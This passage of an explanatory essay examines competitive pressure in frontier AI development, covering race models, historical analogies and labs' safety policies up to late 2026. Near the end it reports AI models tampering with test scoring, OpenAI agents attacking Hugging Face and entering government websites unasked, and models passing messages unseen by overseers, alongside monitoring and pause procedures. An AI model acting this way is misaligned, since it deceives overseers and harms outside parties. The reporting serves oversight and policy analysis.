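In the 2013 model, the competitor with the highest score always wins, whereas real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager generalised the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) by adding a number, *m*, for how decisive a small advantage is. A competitor whose score is 0.2 higher wins 73 percent of the time if *m* is 5, and 98 percent of the time if *m* is 20. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot and giving up safety adds little to the chance of winning, so competitors mostly don't give it up.

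Luck also affects whether it is dangerous for competitors to know each other's capabilities. That knowledge may lead them to relax if they are far apart, or to cut corners if they are close. In an example with two states and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The 2013 warning about too much information thus depends heavily on assuming that a tiny lead settles the race, and early AI research was hardly that predictable.

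Emery-Xu and colleagues then model a race in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests along the way. This makes the race more dangerous, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If neither side knows any capabilities, enmity is 1 and both sides' precautions matter equally, the safety level can fall to half of what it would be if only the winner's precautions mattered. AI companies release one model after another, so this version probably describes them better than one in which a single winner makes a single launch.

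*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, lets competitors wait until they understand the technology better. A laggard holds back if it is far behind or only moderately hostile, but gambles if it is very hostile and has a realistic chance of winning. If that very hostile laggard catches up, the shared risk falls, whereas in the 2013 model a closer race is always more dangerous once capabilities are public. The laggard's gamble fits what Fernández Domingos and Han saw in their volunteers, who took more risks after falling behind. Stafford and his colleagues also found that competitors may respond to safety improvements by using more dangerous versions of the technology, which partly offsets the gain in safety.

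A related model, *The IAEA Solution*, suggests a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But agreements to hold back require each side to know what the other is doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Ignorance of a rival's capabilities may therefore be useful during a race but harmful once the rivals try to stop.

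### Applying the model to Trinity and the LHC

Compton's remark that he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind implies an enmity a little below 1. The *D*/*e* rule cannot be applied to 1942, because he didn't know then how large the American lead was, or whether there was one. By July 1945, Alsos had found the German project years behind and Germany had then surrendered, so *D* was about as large as a lead can be, and the rule implies complete safety. But the organisers carried out the Trinity test between storms, with fallout precautions they had put together in a few weeks.

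The rule fails for Trinity partly because the pressure to hurry came from the Potsdam conference and no longer from a rival, while the model includes only deadlines imposed by competitors. The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team. At Trinity, the fallout landed on ranchers and did little harm to the people who chose the test date, so they had little reason to take precautions even without a rival.

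Atmospheric ignition fits the model even less well. A team in the model can make a disaster less likely by working more carefully, but nobody at Los Alamos could change whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and checking this took almost none of the project's time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues nevertheless use the bomb as an illustration. They write that Teller privately urged the government to delay for more calculations, and that safety received relatively less attention as success became more certain after 1942. Bethe and Serber contradict the first claim, since both recalled that Teller soon gave up his alarm. The second claim is doubtful for the risk of igniting the atmosphere, because Konopinski did his longer calculation from 1943 on. Their better example is Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would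 fail to build one. For him at least, knowing Germany's true position would have removed the reason to race.

The rule gives the right answer for the LHC but explains little. The Tevatron could not match the LHC's energy, and many physicists saw the search for the Higgs as a shared project, so *D* was large and *e* probably small. But enmity depends on how the competitors feel, not on how much the result matters to the rest of the world, and prestige alone can make losing painful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses work by Barnhart, who gives prestige a central role in the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

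As with ignition, more careful work on the collider could not have changed whether a collision could destroy the Earth. The argument over relief valves at Chamonix looks more like the model, since CERN could give up weeks of physics for protection. But a second accident would have damaged only CERN's machine and improved Fermilab's chances. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race over many rounds, fits Chamonix better because the risk falls on the player who ignores safety.

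Competitors in these models understand the danger they are choosing, and largely do so even in the no-information case. Race pressure makes them accept more risk without making them misjudge it. Observing how people behave is necessary to find out whether competition also makes them check their work less carefully.

### Races among structural biologists

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and whoever publishes a shape first gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with standard measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Researchers can use these measures to compare the quality of thousands of projects without relying on anyone's opinion.

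In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) analysed 20,434 protein structures, including only the first for each protein. They used facts known before the work began, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. They then compared promising projects, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. About 10 percent of the promising projects were in a race with another team, compared with 6 percent of the unpromising ones. Scientists finished the promising projects about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

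Adjusting for the size of the molecule, since important proteins might be harder to work on, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared these results with those of the structural-genomics consortia, whose publicly funded scientists aim to map as many proteins as possible. Consortium scientists publish papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, and so have less to gain from being first. The quality of their structures also fell as a protein's importance rose, but much less steeply. If competition explains only the difference between the two groups, it lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and saved a little over four months.

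That estimate is probably cautious, because the consortia may feel some competition themselves. Their scientists were also about a year faster on average than the others, mainly because they seldom wrote papers, and their work was no worse for it.

In an experiment, Hill and Stein then asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, randomly telling each that a rival team was either very unlikely or very likely. Those told a rival was unlikely expected to spend 17 months on the project, and those told one was likely expected to spend 11. Yet an index of the checks they planned was only 3.4 percent lower in the second group, and 5 to 10 percent lower for the most substantial checks, such as repeating the key experiments. Perhaps they would have worked longer hours, or perhaps they didn't want to admit that they would skip checks.

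A wider survey with 8,237 responses found a similar pattern across other sciences. Competition lowered planned quality in ten of eleven groups, and nine of the eleven estimates were statistically significant. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted completed the survey, so respondents may not be typical. Still, the archive and the experiment have different weaknesses and produced similar results.

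This is much better evidence that competition reduces care than the models are, but a poor protein structure can be fixed, while an experiment that ended in a global catastrophe could not be redone. Other scientists later redid much of the rushed work and recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971.

It also matters whether people are competing over the work that might be rushed. Structural biologists hurried the work they were competing over. The LHC's safety reviewers were not looking for the Higgs, and a slower review in 2003 would not have delayed the search. An AI company is closer to the biologists than to CERN in this respect, because safety tests take place between finishing a model and releasing it, and every extra week of testing gives a rival another week.

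### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Some of the people who set out to build general AI worried about a race from the beginning. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and its 2018 charter warned that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

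In the 2013 model, this promise is close to ideal because it reduces enmity towards a trustworthy rival to roughly zero and turns two teams into one. It could help even before anybody acted on it, because a leader who believes the runner-up will assist rather than overtake can be completely safe without fear of losing the race.

The promise works only if the leader believes it, though, and the charter gave outsiders little to rely on. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and was close enough. It would also have to admit to being behind, and companies at the front of a field tend to think they are ahead or soon will be. Two companies could each see themselves as the safety-conscious project that the other should join. Nor does a company's promise apply to the rivals it distrusts, which are the ones it most wants to beat.

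The same charter committed OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. One reasonable argument for this is that outsiders may have little influence over how others build a technology. But as long as a company stays at the cutting edge, it will be a close rival to someone else. OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research in future because of safety and security concerns. In the later race models, publishing less could make a race either safer or more dangerous.

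OpenAI later cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one way its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Its chief executive then published new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). They leave out the promise to step aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) describes a new emphasis on wide access and on society adapting to each level of capability in turn. OpenAI did not take the charter down when the principles appeared, so the clause's status is unclear. There is no sign that the company ever used it.

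### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its leaders came to describe their strategy as a "race to the top". They argue that because other companies will build powerful AI anyway, a company that cares about safety should be among the leaders, where it can study the most capable models and show that safeguards are compatible with commercial success. They expect that customers, employees and governments will then want the same safeguards from its competitors, who will copy them or lose business and staff.

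Armstrong and colleagues did not model safety work that also helps a team compete, but a small change to their model can include it. Suppose that good safety work recovers part of the ground a team loses by doing it, so that the team's score is *c* − *as*, with *a* less than 1. The leader can then maintain a safety level of *D*/(*ae*). With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, recovering half the lost ground doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. If safety work recovers all of it, no team gains by cutting safety, and the race to the bottom disappears.

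But a new team also adds a competitor. If teams don't know any team's capabilities, including their own, the original model gives a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), so a third team entering a race between two reduces safety by a third. To offset this, the newcomer would have to reduce the competitive disadvantage of safety by a third for every team. It might manage that, but being more careful than the others is not enough, particularly if it doesn't win.

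A race to the top is most plausible for the precautions that race pressure threatens least. Competitors have good reason to copy safety measures that also make a product more reliable, such as training a model to follow instructions properly, because customers can notice an unreliable product. They have much less reason to copy a six-month delay, because customers cannot easily tell whether a company did enough to rule out a catastrophe that has never happened.

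Like the reasoning about *q* in the bomb project, the argument also depends on others continuing regardless of what Anthropic does. If they speed up because a strong new competitor has arrived, that competitor has helped create the situation that justified its entry.

### When talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is risky even if nobody is yet racing in earnest. Their reasons were that it can make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners, and that people who believe they are in a race may start one. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2026 chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*.

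The *D*/*e* rule suggests how this could work, because teams act on what they believe the lead and the enmity to be. In the earlier case, with a true lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If alarming talk leads it to believe that its lead is only 0.05, it will cut its safety level to 0.125. If the talk instead raises both sides' enmity to 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 although the lead is unchanged.

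Talk does not always have this effect, because sometimes a rival is close and the talk only describes a race that already exists. But Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with a well-documented case of a boast that backfired. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to convince the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States responded by building its own as fast as it could. In 1961 American officials learned that they had overestimated the Soviet force, which had 4 of these missiles when the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand.

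## 2023 to mid-2026: AI developers cite rivals as a reason to proceed

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for safe AI, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 33,000 people signed the letter, which warned of an "out-of-control race", according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

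The organisers had foreseen the objection that one laboratory's pause would only help the others, so they asked for a pause that included every important developer and that outsiders could verify. They wanted governments to impose one if the companies would not agree. No such pause took place. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Two years later, people involved in testing at OpenAI named xAI among the competitors the company was hurrying to keep up with.

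### Why developers said they could not stop

Anthropic had entered the race because it believed others would build powerful AI anyway, and developers gave the same reason for not stopping. They argued that if a careful company stopped, a less careful one would take the lead. The company that stopped would also lose the revenue, staff and advanced models it needed for safety research, and with them its influence over everyone else.

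Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both suggested around that time that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

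Developers also make the argument about rival countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the Washington Post in July 2024 that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies, and AI that authoritarian governments would use to extend their power. In his mid-2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He also feared that powerful AI could make repression permanent, so he wanted the strongest countries to be democracies.

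The US government agreed about the race but drew a different conclusion about safety. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July and titled *Winning the Race*, proposed removing regulations that might slow American companies, although it also called for government experts to test the most capable models for dangers to national security. Amodei, by contrast, wanted to keep advanced chips from China and require safety tests in the United States.

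The companies' argument is also harder to make than the similar one about atmospheric ignition. If a German bomb was going to ignite the air anyway, an American test could hardly make things worse. But two companies can each build a dangerous AI system, and building one does not prevent the other. Suppose a careful company's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 20 percent chance. The total risk is 20 percent if the careful company stops and 28 percent if both go ahead, assuming the risks are independent. To offset its own risk, the careful company would have to reduce its rival's from 20 percent to about 11 percent.

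So the argument depends on whether a leading company can make its rivals safer. There is some evidence that it can. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such frameworks. But copying a framework is much easier than delaying a model, and the companies did not show that they could persuade one another to delay.

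### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a new model that reasoned at length before answering, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) noted that the newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. One current tester called the change reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", a remark repeated in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

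OpenAI had promised to check whether a determined user could make a model more dangerous by training it further on specialised data, for example about viruses. The sources said it had done so only with older, less capable models. They also objected that testers often worked on unfinished versions instead of the one the public would get.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson referred it to the company's newly revised safety framework.

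OpenAI announced that revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explaining that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. This defence is reasonable up to a point, since a model that differs little from its predecessor needs less new testing, and GPT-4 had been a large step. But it works only if automated tests detect the dangers that matter, and the tests that the sources missed were the slow, expensive ones.

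Outside testers' accounts are more precise. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, said it received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. OpenAI wrote in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, that METR's work on o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, spanned 15 days. METR called this a relatively short time, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety.

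In fifteen days, METR still found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1 percent of its attempts at tasks. In 5 of 24 attempts at making a calculation run faster, the model successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but it could have missed this. OpenAI wrote that reliable detection would probably require studying a model's internal reasoning, which more days of the same tests would not have done.

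By June 2026 OpenAI was giving METR better access. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a version apparently without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published, because METR had received sensitive information. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, so its measured abilities depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

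Testing time for some models almost certainly fell, and people close to the work blamed competition. It is much harder to tell how much this reduced safety, because safety tests have no public archive like the one Hill and Stein used to measure the quality of rushed protein structures. A poor test can also look exactly like a good one if the model turns out to be harmless.

### Safety documents that came after the model

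At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to say whether outsiders, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and said it beat competing models by "meaningful margins". The model card, Google's usual document on how it built and tested a model, appeared 22 days later and contained only a brief section on safety, according to TIME. A 17-page document with details of the tests followed on 28 April and described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

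Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already run safety tests. But within days it offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, because it wanted to get the model to more people "asap". Google also told TIME that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the release, too late for the institute's findings to affect the decision. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks.

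Other companies did much the same. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Meta's document for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report for it by late August.

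A late report does not prove that the testing was late, just as the 1946 date of LA-602 does not prove that nobody calculated the ignition risk before Trinity. But outsiders can find a mistake before the go-ahead only if they see the evidence by then. Writing up finished tests takes much less work than building a model, so the delays suggest that publishing the evidence was a low priority. Competition is a plausible reason, but outsiders could not tell it apart from ordinary carelessness about a voluntary promise.

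### Tegmark's request for a number

In May 2025, Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant". He and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told the Guardian. He hoped that if several companies arrived at a figure together, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules.

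The precedent is weaker than the name suggests, because the three-in-a-million figure was at most a limit on the risk Compton would accept. Any percentage given for AI risk also depends on assumptions that another group could reasonably reject, since there is no theory of intelligence comparable to the physics behind the bomb.

His complaint about the companies is better founded. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but sets no maximum probability. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient after advice from an internal safety group. Without a stated limit, outsiders cannot easily tell whether competition has led the company to tolerate more risk.

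### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised on 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches "High" if it makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI may then release it only with adequate safeguards. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create an entirely new kind of threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well, and must halt development until it has worked out what they should be.

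Under an exception in the "Marginal risk" section, OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model at either level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and share information to show that it is still more protective.

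These conditions make the exception more careful than the reasoning available to the bomb's builders, who in 1942 had to guess what the Germans would do. OpenAI may use the exception only after a rival has released something. Outsiders would also learn from the public announcement that the limit had moved.

The condition about overall risk is the difficult one. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. That is true if the other model is just as capable, cheap and easy to use. Otherwise, a second poorly protected model gives attackers a real advantage. OpenAI would make this assessment itself, while it had a commercial reason to find that the added risk was small.

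If every company followed the same rule, they could not keep lowering one another's standards indefinitely, because each would have to stay more careful than the company it was reacting to. But a single company that ignored the rule could lead all the others to lower their standards to just above its own. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had promised to help a careful rival that was about to succeed. The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to become somewhat less careful in response to a careless rival.

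### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

AI developers did not always put speed ahead of safety testing. In February 2025, days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of its safety team warned Amodei that people might use the model to help make biological weapons. The company was then closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, and its rivals were rushing out their own models. The team offered to work through the night to finish the extra tests within 72 hours. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Amodei replied, "If you do that, you will not do a good job", and told them to take longer.

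After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it late. Amodei called the delay "painful". The delay was short, and the account comes from Anthropic's own people and reflects well on them. Still, the head of a company in a close race gave his testers more time than they had asked for. At Trinity, by contrast, Groves did not accept a delay of two or three days for better weather.

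Three months later Anthropic tightened its safeguards for the release of Claude Opus 4. The company ranks protections by AI Safety Level (ASL) and had released all its earlier models under ASL-2 or lower. It required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make a biological or chemical weapon. ASL-3 meant stronger defences against theft, as well as separate AI systems, called classifiers, that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic could not establish that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the stricter level.

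Anthropic had also changed its rules in the preceding weeks. Its first policy had promised to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a commitment of this kind, saying that working out the next level's tests in advance added needless complexity. On 14 May, about a week before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that weapon makers were more likely to trick the model into answering than to get it from an employee who had stolen it. That may well be right, but changing a standard just before having to meet it invites the suspicion that the company is fitting the standard to the product.

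The classifiers were nevertheless a real precaution, and some competitors introduced similar ones. This is the best evidence for Anthropic's "race to the top". One would also expect the idea to work here, because a company can prepare classifiers in advance and still release its model on time. Anthropic later described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up its most demanding commitment. Since 2023 it had described its policy as a promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which meant pausing if they weren't ready. The new version kept ASL-3 and some other protections regardless of what competitors did, but made the stronger measures Anthropic thought necessary for more capable models into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote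 that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The company told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation were reasons for the decision, according to Firstpost. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a longer explanation: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to build. For instance, security against the most capable foreign intelligence services would probably require government help.

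Competition seems to matter even to the last of these reasons. If a safeguard were not yet possible, a company with no rivals could wait until it was, but a company that feared falling behind would have a reason to change the rule instead.

Ambiguous test results are a separate problem, and the speed of development makes it worse. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with real people could give better evidence, but more powerful models are available before the results arrive, so even a company that wants a careful answer may get it too late to use.

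Anthropic conceded that the danger it described, a responsible developer pausing while reckless ones moved ahead, had "not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Like the bomb project, it based its decision partly on a forecast about rivals. But it published its reasoning, which the bomb project had not done, so outsiders could dispute it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that the old promise was always conditional. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. In 2024 a footnote extended the exception to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people had nevertheless understood the promise as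 binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They disliked the change at first but came to think that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also criticized the old system for giving Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk.

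They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading company would have been a believable warning to governments because the company would have had to sacrifice something. A report that finds the risk too high but justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. Anthropic also mostly judges its own progress, since the policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. Eleven other companies had followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks, and some might now use its retreat as an excuse to weaken theirs.

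The new reports may therefore improve risk assessment while the limit loosens. The policy also raised one important threshold. Previously, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could replace one of its entry-level researchers. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic now only recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at that point.

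An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in response to competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
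| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields that affect international security. The commitment to delay while in the lead closely resembles the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. However, if Anthropic cannot tell how close its competitors are, it lacks the "clear evidence" that would oblige it to wait, so secrecy among rivals favours going ahead. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, and the latest version still included the appendix on competitors.

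### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, less than two months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and restricted access to it because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In his mid-2026 essay, Amodei wrote that such models could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security.

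The new policy did not require Anthropic to restrict the model, so the company did so on its own judgement. Williams and Freund had noticed that the policy's February version no longer mentioned cyber operations, which Anthropic had earlier been assessing as a possible danger. A weaker written rule did not make the company careless in this case, but outsiders have less reason to rely on judgement that the company could change at any time.

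Restricting a release also sets a developer back less in a race than stopping development. Anthropic gave up sales to most potential customers, but it could still use the model internally, learn from it and build the next one. Waiting set it back even less if no competitor had an equally capable model. All three of Anthropic's examples of restraint concerned people misusing a model to make weapons or attack computers. None tested whether the company would hold back because it feared losing control of the model. That danger would probably require it to delay development as well as sales.

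Amodei took Mythos Preview as proof that voluntary rules and published reports were no longer enough. He proposed that independent experts test every model above a certain level of computing power for the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release if the risks were unacceptable. Such a law would weaken the argument that caution puts one American company at a disadvantage to another, but not the argument about China. It would also control releases rather than the speed of development, and a few months later the companies themselves began asking for a slowdown.

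## July to December 2026: rival companies call for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of competing AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society might need a way to gain time, but that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

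Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei, the two heads of research at OpenAI, the chief scientist of Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They have a large say in how fast their companies go, so they were describing pressure they felt themselves. That makes the statement better evidence of race pressure than an outsider's guess. But believing in this pressure is also convenient for them, because it gives them an excuse.

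They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability appear in a country or the world, and suggests that it may be good to start with rules inside the United States. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories. It wants the government to use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

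Some signatories added blunter comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. OpenAI stopped part of its training within weeks, but not in the way Gao had hoped.

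### The attack on Hugging Face and the August pause

That summer, during a test of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack had nothing to do with their task. It hurt no one and did little economic damage, but OpenAI had not been watching closely enough to prevent it. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months OpenAI's models had been able to leave messages for one another in training, and that the company noticed only after the attack.

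On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the incident, it had stopped its most capable models from running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, on its research computers. It then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

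The incident was one of two reasons for the slowdown. The other was a model called Astra, which OpenAI judged on 7 August might be at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards for a model at that level while it is still in development. Part of the slowdown therefore followed from a rule that OpenAI had written before it knew what it would have to give up to follow it. It is unclear how much the company would have done because of the rule alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on those it considered riskiest. After the attack, it began monitoring all of them.

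Under the new procedure, the monitoring system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Unlike Compton's condition for stopping the bomb, this one is written down, and it requires staff to presume danger until somebody shows otherwise.

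The monitoring also uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A two-week pause delays a company once, but monitoring adds this overhead to every run, and a rival that monitors less can use the computing power it saves to get ahead.

Anthropic did not join the pause. It said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This may have been true in a narrow sense, because OpenAI had paused to fix particular weaknesses in its own systems. But in June Anthropic had published a report that Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. Because its closest competitor had paused in August, Anthropic would have lost less ground by slowing down then than at almost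 any other time.

### The September pause and a model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI paused work again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, as it later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had also disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation. In August, OpenAI had described new controls to keep risky work away from the internet, but these had evidently left a gap. It resumed training without live internet access.

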